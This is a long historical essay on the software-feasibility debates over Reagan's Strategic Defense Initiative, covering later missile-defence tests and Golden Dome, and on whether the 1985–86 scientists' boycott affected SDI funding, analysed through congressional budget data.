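|---|---|
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 156% |
| 99% | 365% |

Satellites with their own sensors would do better than this, since they could choose nearby targets and perhaps see which missiles had already exploded. But the penalty would probably still rise as the defence tried to destroy nearly everything, as Reagan had asked.

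Extra shots would also be expensive. By the group's figures, a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the earth's surface, so if all the missiles rose from one place, only one satellite in forty could fire at them during the boost phase. SDIO would have to orbit about forty satellites to put one more within range. The group accepted this expense and warned SDIO not to save money on hardware by writing cleverer software, since the cheaper system might not work.

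The group made an exception for the midcourse phase, where computers would have to predict where all the warheads were going and stop too many of them from reaching one area. This required information from the whole battle. The group thought this coordination would substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through, but admitted that the software for it was hard to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on simulation.

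### The debates at MIT and Stanford

In the autumn of 1985, Parnas and two members of the panel debated publicly at MIT whether SDI's computing requirements could be met. CPSR's Boston chapter recorded the debate on video, and Jacky, who reported on it for the CPSR newsletter, recalls that the national press covered it. The moderator, MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, began by describing what SDI would involve. The audience laughed when he said that planners expected the system to maintain "a consistent distributed database". Keeping identical records on computers in different places is difficult even when they are not under attack.

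Parnas spoke against SDI with Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written a well-known book on the limits of what computers should do. Parnas argued that nobody could know the software would work when needed. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate, Bowyer (2002) reports that Parnas's practical standard for trust was a driver's confidence that her car will start when she turns the key. According to Bowyer's *Video Review*, Weizenbaum argued that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications were unknowable in advance.

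Seitz, who had invented an early parallel computer called the Cosmic Cube, argued that the system was feasible and presented the panel's design. He said that engineers understood hierarchies well, that hierarchies divide naturally into modules, which are easier to build and test, and that the choice of design mattered much more than the choice of programming technique. Cohen replied to Parnas's published papers and suggested that the software's size might be turned into an asset. He cited the space shuttle as a large, complex program that worked. Parnas answered that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, but the president could not call the Soviet Union to delay a nuclear war.

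Bowyer compared SDI with five other applications to see whether any was a fair analogy, looking at properties that make software hard to design and test:

| Application | Must respond in real time | Faces an intelligent adversary | Needs coordinated, distributed computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | Yes | No |
| Telephone switching | Yes | No | Partially |
| Space shuttle | Yes | No | No |
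| Nuclear power plant | Yes | No | No |
| Fighter jet | Yes | Yes | No |
| SDI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fighter jet came closest, but pilots fly the same jet many times, and engineers can correct its software between missions.

Bowyer summed up the debate, admitting that he was simplifying, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." He thought Parnas had won the technical argument. This seems a little unfair to the panel, which had proposed its design largely so that engineers could test it in pieces. The two sides actually disagreed about whether the results of those tests would hold for the whole system in a war.

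That question came up more directly at Stanford on 19 December, when Parnas debated Lipton. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member, posted an account in the email forum Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) and warned that it contained his impressions and might be biased. Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher Study's design and proposed having no central battle-management system. Each satellite would carry its own sensors, weapons and computer. Different companies would write the software, and he joked that even the KGB could write some of it. Satellites might exchange advice but would not depend on it. He compared this to the American banking system, which consists of many independent parts, has never been tested as a whole, and works reasonably well.

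Parnas answered that a collection of satellites is still a system even if nobody calls it one. He thought the problem was so hard that the satellites would need to share everything they knew, which would make them depend on one another again. He also described a fraudster who made a $38,000 cheque with one bank's magnetic code and another bank's name. The two banks sent it back and forth until somebody noticed, and by then the money was gone. Lipton replied that the banking system had not collapsed. He was right, but a single fraudster does not try to make every bank fail in the same half-hour, as a nuclear attacker would try to do to the satellites.

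Parnas also pointed out that nobody had shown that the layers of the defence would fail independently. If they did, three layers that each stop 80 per cent of warheads would let through 68 of 8,500. If, for illustration, there were also a 5 per cent chance that one shared mistake disabled all three layers, the average number getting through would be 0.95 × 68 + 0.05 × 8,500, or about 490. The shared mistake would account for 425 of those.

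Using many suppliers, as Lipton proposed, would help with ordinary programming errors, but much less if every supplier relied on the same wrong intelligence about Soviet decoys. The Eastport group recommended experiments on whether separate teams writing the same program made the same errors, and said that if they did, that would be a reason not to rely on separate teams.

### McCarthy's challenge

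John McCarthy of Stanford thought that critics like Parnas were misusing the authority of computer science. At the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, a physicist who defended SDI, he wrote to three congressmen with influence over its budget. In one letter, McCarthy (1985) claimed that SDI's opponents "have no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". He thought they were "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause.

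McCarthy was right that no theorem sets a maximum size for a correct program, but Parnas had not claimed that one did. Parnas argued as an engineer, from how people make software reliable and which of those methods a missile defence would rule out. The Eastport group also said that no laws or formulae could accurately predict whether a large software project would succeed. If so, McCarthy had no more basis in computer science for predicting success than Parnas had for predicting failure, and both had to argue from experience.

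McCarthy's main evidence from experience was the telephone network. He wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and had worked from the moment AT&T switched it on. In his working notes from three days earlier, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he had put the program's length at about ten million lines, so the congressmen probably should not have relied heavily on the larger figure. Even ten million lines would be an impressive precedent, because the Fletcher Study expected SDI to need a program of that size.

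Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories also cited the telephone network when he testified with Parnas in the Senate that December. Gordon reported him as saying that the network was more reliable than its components and kept working despite small failures. Parnas replied that people used the telephone system constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

Readers of the Arms-Discussion Digest also disputed the comparison with the telephone system. Barry Shein of Boston University passed on stories from a friend who had developed software at Bell, which typically ended with the punchline "Whooops, there went New York City!" Shein explained that a caller in Manhattan whose line went dead would simply redial, unaware that 25,000 other calls had failed at the same time. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto agreed that the experience might not carry over to SDI, but insisted that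 the telephone system was far more complex than anything else people had built. He added that it had worked for many years before software played a significant part. AT&T's programmers were therefore automating a job the company already understood, whereas nobody had ever fought off a missile attack.

McCarthy also found that hardware had caused nearly all the delays and cost overruns in past military and space programmes. Software was a small part of the cost, so he thought SDI could afford to spend much more on it. The space shuttle gave him some support. The Eastport group noted that its software had delayed launches but had never produced an error in the code that controlled the critical parts of ascent and descent. However, the group thought money would help only if the design was simple, because "Excessively complex software can not be produced at any cost."

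In September McCarthy gave a longer account of his views in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), written for an online forum on the dangers of computers. He argued that if the physics permitted a good missile defence, people could write and verify the programs, though it would take dedicated work. He also argued that the Soviet Union would not attack at the first sign of deployment, because uncertainty had always made waiting look better than attacking, and "it may be that no-one will be able to be sure" how good SDI was. This last point comes very close to Parnas's main claim, but McCarthy thought SDI worth building anyway because he believed that even partial protection was good.

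### Whether a partial defence would be enough

Most of SDI's defenders agreed with McCarthy that partial protection could be useful. Buchsbaum told the senators that critics were wrongly demanding perfect software. The Eastport group did not expect early deployments to be near-perfect, but thought they could make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed, and that by 2000–2010 Soviet planners might no longer feel reasonably sure of success. McCarthy wrote in his working notes that the attacker had software problems too, because Soviet decoys would depend on programs that were hard to debug and that Soviet engineers could not test against a real American defence.

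SDIO later developed a plan that showed how much an imperfect defence might achieve. A 1988 Office of Technology Assessment report gave a simplified example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it chooses warheads at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through, and about 312 targets survive.

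A defence that knows where each warhead is going can save more than twice as many targets. It first uses 500 interceptors to protect the 500 targets that face only one warhead. It then uses the other 500 to protect targets that face three, which saves another 166, for a total of 666. SDIO called this "adaptive preferential defense". It might work well for missile silos, where losing some is tolerable, but it would be a terrible way to defend cities.

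The plan also conflicted with the Eastport group's advice. To choose which targets to save, computers would need to track warheads from the whole attack, tell them from decoys and assign interceptors centrally. Independent satellites are easier to test, but they cannot make these choices well without the coordination that the group wanted to avoid. The group had still kept midcourse coordination because it was so valuable, although it would be the hardest part to test.

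Parnas thought his argument also applied to a partial defence. According to Caulkins, he told the Stanford audience that even if Americans did not trust the software, Soviet leaders would have to assume that it might work, and would make decisions that were bad for the United States, such as building more missiles. SDI's supporters agreed that Soviet planners would be uncertain but expected this to deter an attack, a disagreement that computer science could not settle.

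### Simulation as a substitute for war

The supporters' other main hope was simulation. McCarthy told the congressmen that engineers could create simulated battles more complex and more stressful than a real attack. The Eastport group was more cautious, writing that simulation could largely but not completely replace traditional testing if SDIO carried it out "with unprecedented thoroughness and finesse."

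The group wanted several independent simulators, so that comparing them would reveal errors, and outside academics to check them. "Red teams" would invent attacks, and the simulations would include the destruction of some of the defence's own components to test how it coped. Engineers would also feed false data to satellites already in orbit and watch how the real software responded. The group thought openness would improve the work and make it more credible, so it did not want SDIO to keep all this at one secret facility.

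These plans partly answered Parnas's objection that simulated attacks rest on guesses. Red teams would make more imaginative guesses than the programmers. Computers could also simulate thousands of battles and find many ordinary errors, especially those that appear only under heavy load. But the red teams would still be Americans guessing at Soviet secrets, and all the simulations might rest on the same false assumption about a decoy. McCarthy's other method, mathematical proof, would not avoid this problem because, as he acknowledged in his notes, it too would require a simulated environment.

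### What Congress's advisers concluded in 1988

Late in 1985 Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether SDI was feasible, and specifically whether it could meet its software requirements. The office put Parnas and Seitz on the same advisory panel, with the physicist Richard Garwin, executives from defence companies and others. It held a workshop on SDI software in January 1987, delivered a classified report that August, and published an unclassified version, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, in May 1988. The Defense Department blocked publication of the last three chapters, which dealt with Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the defence itself.

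The Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time the country used it in a real war. It explained that "significant" meant "large enough to take seriously". It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall of 90 per cent or more in performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. It also thought there might always be unresolvable questions about the software's dependability. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after extensive use and modification, as Parnas had argued.

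The office found no adequate model for building and testing software of this kind. The United States had experience only with terminal defences. A boost-phase defence would need technologies untried in battle, and a midcourse defence would probably make the software more complex than any in existence. The system might not even pass the more realistic tests that engineers could devise in peacetime. The office saw little sign of progress on methods for testing the system safely or changing it without introducing new dangers.

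SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They said the country had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship-defence system without testing either completely. The Minuteman comparison has the same limits as the Eastport group's comparison with offensive missiles, because these missiles do not have to coordinate with one another after launch. AEGIS is a closer comparison because it tracks and shoots at many targets, but the Navy could exercise it at sea against real aircraft and missiles.

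The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* said the system would "likely" suffer a catastrophic failure, a stronger claim than the office had made. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the finding under the heading "Incorrect Assertions". The office had supported Parnas's claim that nobody could have firm grounds for confidence in the software, but it had not called the software impossible and gave no number for the risk of failure.

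### Why physicists agreed more than computer scientists

Physicists and computer scientists both disagreed among themselves about SDI, but physicists could agree in public on much more of the technical case. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton attributes much of the difference to "disciplinary repertoires", the established knowledge and mathematical rules that experts use to analyse a new problem. In the 1950s scientists already knew that missile defence would need fast computers, but the government's leading science advisers were mostly physicists with no accepted way to analyse the risks of software. They calculated what radars and interceptors could do and largely left out the software. Slayton argues that advisers could speak with authority about the risk of catastrophic software failure only decades later, after computing had become an established science.

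In the 1980s, a physicist could calculate how much energy a laser needed to destroy a missile and compare that with what existing lasers could deliver. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society reported that beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. Supporters could dispute the assumptions, but they had to offer different numbers.

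Computer scientists had few comparable numbers. The Eastport group explained that a realistic experiment on programming methods would need many large teams working for years, and that researchers could not control for differences in the programmers' skill. Small experiments were affordable but might reveal nothing about large projects. The group wrote that many well-known papers on programming languages and operating systems had "a distinct flavor of literary criticism". It expected SDIO to settle questions about lasers by experiment but to choose its software methods partly on anecdotes and the judgement of experienced people.

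Slayton's explanation fits the arguments of 1985 well. McCarthy could say that the critics had no basis in computer science because the field had no formula to refute him, and Parnas had to rely on years of experience that others could interpret differently. The explanation is incomplete, because many computer scientists also depended on the Pentagon for money. Still, Parnas, Lipton and Seitz agreed on much, including that large programs always contain errors and that the Fletcher Study's design would not work. They disagreed mostly about what a decentralised design would allow engineers to infer, and no accepted method could settle that.

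### Dhahran, 1991

The United States never built the system that Parnas criticised, so later events can test only parts of his argument. In the Gulf War, the Army used the Patriot, a ground-based system it had designed mainly to shoot down aircraft, against Iraqi Scud missiles. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's General Accounting Office traced the failure to the way the software calculated time.

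The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimal, and the computer cut it off after 24 bits. This made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error had reached about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar looked for the missile in the wrong place, found nothing and dropped the track.

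The Army had expected crews to move Patriots often and run them for only a few hours at a time. Israeli forces had noticed the problem two weeks earlier, and programmers had written a correction, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. The designers had misjudged how crews would use the system, as Parnas had feared would happen with SDI. His point about repairs applies even more clearly, because the programmers needed days to correct the error and would have had only minutes in a nuclear attack.

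The failure also has some bearing on the Eastport group's design. The error disabled one battery and left the others working, as the group would have predicted. But any battery with the same software would have failed in the same way if its crew had left it running long enough, so the batteries' errors were not independent. The bug was simple, and a long test run would probably have revealed it. Dhahran therefore does not show that thorough testing is useless, or that nobody can trust a smaller system after years of use and repair.

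### Intercept tests since the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, US government planners turned to smaller threats, such as a few missiles from a hostile state or an accidental launch. Bowyer quoted an assessment that the United States had tried 20 times in about 15 years to hit a target by direct collision and had succeeded six times, including three of the 13 attempts in the last five years. None of the tests used a realistic enemy that tried to hide or manoeuvre, or a real battle-management system that combined data from many sensors.

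Bowyer found that his students usually accepted Parnas's argument about SDI but thought that a defence against a handful of warheads might work. This seemed inconsistent, because Parnas had argued that nobody could know the specifications. Bowyer suggested that engineers could allow for some of the unknowns by building far more capacity than a small attack would require, as bridge designers add a margin of safety. Nobody could imagine such a margin against thousands of Soviet warheads.

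A margin does not help if the enemy's decoys fool every interceptor. Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at the contractor TRW, alleged that the company knew its software for telling warheads from decoys performed far worse than it had told the government. A team that reviewed the programs found them "well designed" and said they worked properly, provided that the Pentagon's information about the enemy's warheads and decoys was correct. Bowyer pointed out that this dependence on correct information was the weakness Parnas had emphasised more than fifteen years earlier.

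The defence the United States eventually deployed has interceptors in Alaska and California and is meant for small attacks by countries such as North Korea. By the end of 2023 its interceptors had hit their targets in about 12 of 21 tests, or 57 per cent. Commanders can fire several interceptors at each warhead. If the interceptors fail independently, four would have a 97 per cent chance of stopping one warhead (1 − 0.43⁴). If they fail for a shared reason, such as a decoy that fools their sensors, firing four may be little better than firing one.

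Many of the known failures involved hardware, including interceptors that did not separate from their boosters, which gives some support to McCarthy's view that software is seldom the main cause of trouble. The tests provide much less evidence about whether the software could handle a large attack, because they have mostly involved one target at a time and conditions that the testers largely controlled. Twenty-one tests are also too few to show high reliability, even if all of them had been realistic.

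### Larger proofs

Program verification has improved far more than Parnas expected. In 1985 he said that every proof he had seen was for a program of under 500 lines. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the central part of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code in the language C. Around the same time the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues verified most of a C compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions.

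A computer checks these proofs, which addresses Parnas's complaint that long proofs often contain mistakes that only their author has had a chance to find. The machine-checked proofs also make McCarthy's confidence in verification look more reasonable than it did in 1985. Engineers could now use such proofs for the parts of a missile defence that do not depend on guessing what the enemy will do, such as the code that prevents an unauthorised launch. The Eastport group had suggested proofs for that kind of code.

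The proofs do not answer his objection that a proof helps little if the specification is wrong. Also, 8,700 lines is less than a thousandth of the ten million that the Fletcher Study estimated SDI would need, although a simpler design might need proofs only for a small core.

### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of a national missile defence in January 2025, when he ordered a project that the government later named Golden Dome. His order called for a defence against attacks by major powers as well as smaller countries, and for interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase. In May 2025 he said the system would cost $175 billion and be working in about three years.

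Parnas's objections apply again to a defence against Russia or China, but largely not to one against North Korea. Boost-phase interceptors would once more leave programmers no time to correct errors, and a major power could attack the satellites and design new decoys. A margin of safety would also cost much more because, as the Eastport group explained in 1985, each extra satellite within range of a launch site requires many more in orbit.

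Some of the group's ideas have become more practical. In 1985 the group could not decide whether a defence should have 40,000 small satellites or 400 large ones, but it suspected that many small ones would survive better. Companies now build and launch communications satellites by the thousand and update their software in orbit. Operators could continuously test the tracking and communications of a defence made of similar satellites, and today's computers could simulate far more battles than SDIO's could.

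These advances help with ordinary errors and with the failure of individual satellites. They do not help engineers predict how Russian or Chinese decoys will behave, or whether one wrong assumption about them would make every satellite fail at once. Following the Eastport group's advice would mean settling the battle-management design before choosing the weapons, building prototypes that the government is willing to discard, and letting independent researchers check the simulations, which is a lot to do in three years.

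## What the boycott achieved

The boycott is easier to judge because its organisers said in advance what they hoped it would do. Physics Today reported in July 1985 that the Cornell organisers called scientists' participation crucial to SDI. The merged pledge, excerpted by the American Physical Society, ended with the hope of persuading the public and Congress. The boycott could therefore have worked by leaving SDIO short of good researchers, changing votes in Congress or shifting public opinion. It might also have changed the scientists' own profession, whatever became of SDI.

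### Whether SDIO ran short of scientists

Parnas made the boldest claim about the supply of researchers, writing in 1986 that if everyone who knew SDI could not produce a trustworthy shield refused to take part, "there will be no program", a remark that Science for the People reprinted. SDIO never seems to have come close to such a shortage. Colonel Leon DeLorme, a spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times in May 1986 that the division working with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of the year and could pay for only 10 per cent of them. On those figures, the division could fund about 300 projects, and the pledge would have had to remove the other 2,700 proposals before any money went unspent.

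The figure of 3,000 is somewhat doubtful. Ionson had already claimed about as many in October 1985, so DeLorme may have been counting the same proposals again, and some of them were probably only short white papers. But even if two-thirds were worthless, IST would still have had more than three serious applicants for every grant.

The organisers could reply that SDIO had plenty of applicants but not the best ones. Ionson's orders had been to "get the most brilliant minds in our country involved". Steve Nadis, who reported on the boycott for Science for the People, wrote that Ionson later fell back on the view that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one." The magazine opposed SDI, and Nadis did not say where Ionson made the remark. If Ionson did say it, he was conceding that some first-rate people had turned him down. In October 1987 an SDIO spokesman would not say whether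 the office had settled for less capable researchers, and called the question "the realm of hypothetics".

SDI did lose some researchers to the boycott. Donald Probstein, an MIT mechanical engineer and missile expert, refused SDI money reluctantly because other funding was scarce. Someone like him is much harder to replace than an astronomer who would never have applied. But 43 per cent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had not signed, and IST needed only a few hundred good proposals from the whole country. Nobody seems to have compared the quality of the work IST got with what it might have got without the boycott.

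A small number of people can stop a project if it depends on them. Nadis compared the boycott to a 1957 declaration by 18 prominent West German scientists that they would not take part in a proposed atomic bomb project. He credited them with stopping it. That is probably too generous, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but the country did have few other people who could have led such a project. SDI, by contrast, could draw on thousands of engineers in industry and the national laboratories, most of whom had not been asked to sign the pledge.

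Academics also did only a small part of the work. Worden, the aide to SDI's director, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic research. Universities received between 5 and 6 per cent of SDI's budget in 1986, after a rough adjustment for inflation. The national laboratories could take on SDI projects regardless of individual physicists' views. Brookhaven, which did not design weapons, started an $11.5 million neutron-beam facility and a $4 million facility for studying the effects of radiation.

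### The fall in university money in 1987

SDI's payments to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then fell 24 per cent to $101.3 million in 1987, according to Krinsky in Science for the People. These figures are in constant 1982 dollars, so inflation does not explain the changes. The fall came the year after the organisers announced 6,500 signatures, so the boycott may have contributed to it, but the timing alone does not prove it.

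A general shortage of money cannot have caused the fall in SDIO's campus spending, because the programme as a whole was still growing. Hale (1987), testifying to a House committee for the Congressional Budget Office, put SDI's real growth that year at 17 per cent. Professors may have refused the money, or SDIO may have preferred to spend it elsewhere, and there is some evidence for the second explanation.

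Hale found that SDIO was moving towards weapons it could build soon. Weapons that destroy a missile by hitting it received 42.6 per cent of the money for weapons in 1986 and 46.4 per cent in 1987, at the expense of lasers and particle beams. Spending on experiments with hardware was also generally growing faster than spending on new technology. SDI's managers wanted some weapons to be ready for full-scale development in the early 1990s, and some of their supporters in Congress wanted to move faster. According to Physics Today (1987), Senator Dan Quayle, Representative Jack Kemp and other conservatives wrote to Reagan that ten more years of feasibility studies were "not politically sustainable". They wanted a simpler, mostly ground-based defence in operation by the end of the decade. Contractors would build most of such a system, leaving little role for university researchers in fields such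 as semiconductor crystal growth.

Krinsky's totals are also an uncertain guide to funding from IST, the office the pledge targeted. If IST received 3 per cent of the SDI account in 1986, as it did later, it had about $84 million. Universities received $133.4 million that year, so more than a third of their money would have come from other parts of SDIO. Much of it may have gone to large laboratories that universities ran for the government, where one or two contracts could account for a change of $32 million.

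SDIO's plans for 1988 do not suggest that it lacked researchers willing to take its money. It had put $13 million of IST's money into each of its two weapons programmes in 1987 and requested $28 million each for 1988. A shortage of willing professors would have shown up in, for example, IST grants that researchers declined or money left unspent at the end of the year.

### What Congress took out of the budget

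Congress votes on money by fiscal year, which begins in October of the previous calendar year. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, which lists the budgets of SDIO and its successors. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|
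| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% |

Congress cut SDI's request by 22 per cent for 1985, before anybody had signed a pledge. It cut the 1986 request by about the same proportion in the autumn and winter of 1985, while the pledge was spreading, but still doubled the programme's funding. It made deeper cuts for 1987 and 1988, after the organisers had announced the pledge totals. If Congress had granted 78 per cent of the request in those two years, SDI would have received roughly $1 billion more.

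The $1 billion is a rough measure of how much the boycott might help to explain, but other causes would account for part of it. Legislators also tend to cut more from a request that grows quickly, and the president's request had risen by 30 per cent in 1987. The appropriation itself rose every year until 1990, so the boycott at most slowed the programme's growth.

The House and Senate differed on SDI funding by much more than either changed its own figure from 1987 to 1988. The House authorised $2.9 billion for 1987 and $3.1 billion for 1988, while the Senate authorised $3.9 billion and $4.5 billion. The same scientists were lobbying both chambers, so the gap must have come from something else, most obviously the Democrats' large and long-standing majority in the House. The House had favoured less funding from the beginning, when it voted to appropriate $1.1 billion for 1985 and the Senate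 $1.6 billion.

The administration also asked for less than it had planned. Early in 1987 it expected to request $6.3 billion for 1989, according to Hale, but the next year it requested $4.5 billion. It had planned to spend $37.1 billion between 1988 and 1992, but Congress eventually provided $18.3 billion, about half.

### Deficits, the missile treaty and the physicists' study

SDI was expensive enough to worry people who had no opinion on its technology. It took 4 per cent of the Pentagon's research and development money in 1984 and 9 per cent in 1987, and under the administration's plans it would have taken 23 per cent by 1992. The total was unlikely to grow much, so other weapons projects would have had to shrink. In 1988 the SDI Organization asked for almost as much as the Army's entire research budget. A 1985 law also required the federal deficit to fall each year. Even members of Congress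 who liked SDI had good reason to vote for less than the administration requested if they had a tank or aircraft programme to protect.

In October 1985 officials announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States could test lasers and other new kinds of missile defence in space. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who generally supported defence spending, argued that the Senate had approved a stricter treaty in 1972 and that the president could not change its meaning on his own. Congress then limited the tests that SDIO could pay for. Richard Perle, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon and supported SDI, told Science for the People that if Congress continued this way, "they will have effectively killed the program." The pledge's organisers had also warned that SDI endangered treaties, but Nunn's argument was about constitutional law and did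 not depend on their warnings.

The American Physical Society published its study of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, in April 1987. It had set up the study group because physicists disagreed so much after Reagan's speech. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories chaired the group, and the government gave its members access to classified work. The group found that the weapons fell short a hundredfold or more in power and beam quality, and concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether they could provide an effective defence.

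SDI's supporters could say that a signer of the boycott pledge was no expert or disliked Reagan, but they had to answer the physicists' study with calculations. The study also undercut SDI's timetable, because the program's managers wanted to choose technologies for development in the early 1990s and the physicists thought that nobody would know enough by then.

Judging by the budget record, the study had less effect than its reputation suggests. In March, a month before it came out, Hale described a request of $1,104 million for beam weapons in 1988, down from the $1,582 million SDIO had planned a year earlier. The appropriation for SDI as a whole then rose. The study probably strengthened members of Congress who already wanted to hold the programme back, and it may have helped to keep the 1988 cut deep, but SDIO was turning away from beam weapons for its own reasons.

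### After the Cold War

SDI's funding fell most sharply as the Soviet threat receded. About a year after the Berlin Wall opened, Congress cut the program's budget from $4.0 billion for 1990 to $2.9 billion for 1991. By then people had stopped talking about the pledge, so it cannot have been the main reason for the cut.

In January 1991 television showed Patriot missiles apparently destroying Iraqi Scuds. At the end of that month President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's goal to stopping limited attacks, and Congress raised the next appropriation to $4.1 billion. In May 1993 President Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, replaced SDIO with the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which concentrated on shorter-range missiles. Congress gave the new organisation $2.8 billion for 1994, a quarter less than SDIO received the year before.

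Missile defence funding recovered after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. They provided $3.4 billion for 1996, when Clinton had requested $2.9 billion, and $3.8 billion for 1998, when he had requested $2.6 billion. Elections and foreign events seem to have affected the budget far more than scientists did, both when it rose and when it fell.

### What people said at the time

SDIO officials denied that the boycott had any effect. Ionson told the Los Angeles Times in May 1986 that it would "not have any impact on the program whatsoever", and an SDIO spokesman told Science for the People much the same in October 1987. They had reason to deny it, because admitting that the programme was losing talent would have invited more cuts.

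In the autumn of 1985 General Abrahamson, SDI's director, said that only "a very few" sincere diehards still opposed the program. A year later he said he was disappointed and that "we're losing a little bit." He complained that opponents were signing people up, that this was "having a lot of impact", and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. This is the best testimony in the boycott's favour, because Abrahamson had every reason to play it down. But he was talking about support for SDI in general and did not say that any project was short of staff. He may also have found it convenient to blame a campaign, since Congress kept cutting his budget requests.

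The organisers made fairly modest claims. Gronlund thought the boycott, combined with the other bad publicity, "made it easier for critics in Congress to make their case." James Melcher, who had taken the pledge round MIT's engineering departments, was sure it had some influence within universities but thought boasting about that influence might destroy it. Robert Herman, a lobbyist for the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the effect was hard to measure but opponents at least had more ammunition.

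Nadis reported that some congressional aides, whom he did not name, called the boycott the biggest event so far in the debate. One aide told him that support for SDI in Congress was now "very thin" but could not tell how much the boycott had contributed. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, a Democrat who wanted to curb the programme, praised the scientists and engineers for tearing "the veil of hype" from it. Politicians often credit experts for positions they already hold, so this is better evidence that Johnston found the scientists useful than that they changed his mind.

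The historical work does not settle what the boycott achieved either. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, judged SDI a classic case of misplaced faith in technology. York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, but their judgement of the programme does not show what the boycott achieved. Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* examines the boycott directly, as a social movement. She argues that the scientists crossed the usual line between science and politics, and that their choice of language allowed them to challenge military research on campus while forming identities that still fitted their institutions. Her argument concerns how the scientists spoke and thought of themselves, and she does not rest it on any change in the budget.

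### How to separate the boycott from the criticism

Scientists refused the money and criticised the programme at nearly the same time, and often the same people did both. The Union of Concerned Scientists released its poll of physicists in March 1986, and the boycott's organisers announced their signatures on 13 May. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), from industrial and government scientists, is dated 19 June. Congress voted on the 1987 budget after all three, so the timing of the cut doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether any did.

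Congress had also heard from eminent critics before the pledge existed. Physics Today reported that by the end of May 1985 the Union had signed up about 1,000 scientists against SDI, including 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences and 54 Nobel laureates. The boycott must therefore have contributed something those names could not, most likely evidence of sincerity. Signing a statement requires no sacrifice, but someone who gives up a grant has shown that they mean it. However, many who signed the pledge were giving up very little, and a senator who asked around would have found this out.

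Better evidence might still exist in the archives. IST's files could show whether reviewers' scores fell after the pledge spread, and whether they fell further in fields where many people had signed. Committee papers and members' letters could show whether legislators mentioned the refusals or only the technical objections. A historian could also check whether support for cutting SDI rose more among House members whose districts contained a department that had signed than among other members. National events would presumably have affected both groups about equally, so a larger rise in the first group could reflect the boycott's influence. The comparison would miss any effect the boycott had through the national press, and university towns may have been turning against Reagan anyway.

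Some of the most damaging criticism came from people who had not refused SDI funding. A March 1987 report by Johnston and Senator William Proxmire, based on interviews with more than 60 scientists who worked on SDI, found that a near-term defence would destroy at most 16 per cent of Soviet warheads. That month George Miller of Livermore and the former defence secretary Harold Brown told Congress that the Soviet Union could easily defeat any defence the United States might deploy by the end of the century. Roy Woodruff had run Livermore's weapons programmes and managed its X-ray laser research, so he could judge claims about the laser. He left his post in October 1985 because he thought his colleagues Edward Teller and Lowell Wood were giving policymakers far too hopeful an account of it.

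If the boycott had kept every sceptic out of SDI, Congress would have lost these witnesses. Parnas, too, had learned about the panel he criticised by serving on it for a while. Refusing to work on SDI could therefore undermine criticism from inside the programme, though this doesn't make refusal a mistake, since most academics were never going to see classified test results.

### What the public noticed

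Philip Anderson, the Princeton Nobel laureate, told The Press in October 1985 that an important aim was to show people that scientists did not expect SDI to work. The share of Americans who thought a Star Wars system could work fell by only four points between January and November that year, about as much as such polls can vary by chance. The Union of Concerned Scientists had also been running a $90,000 campaign that included television commercials in the Washington area and a full-page newspaper advertisement.

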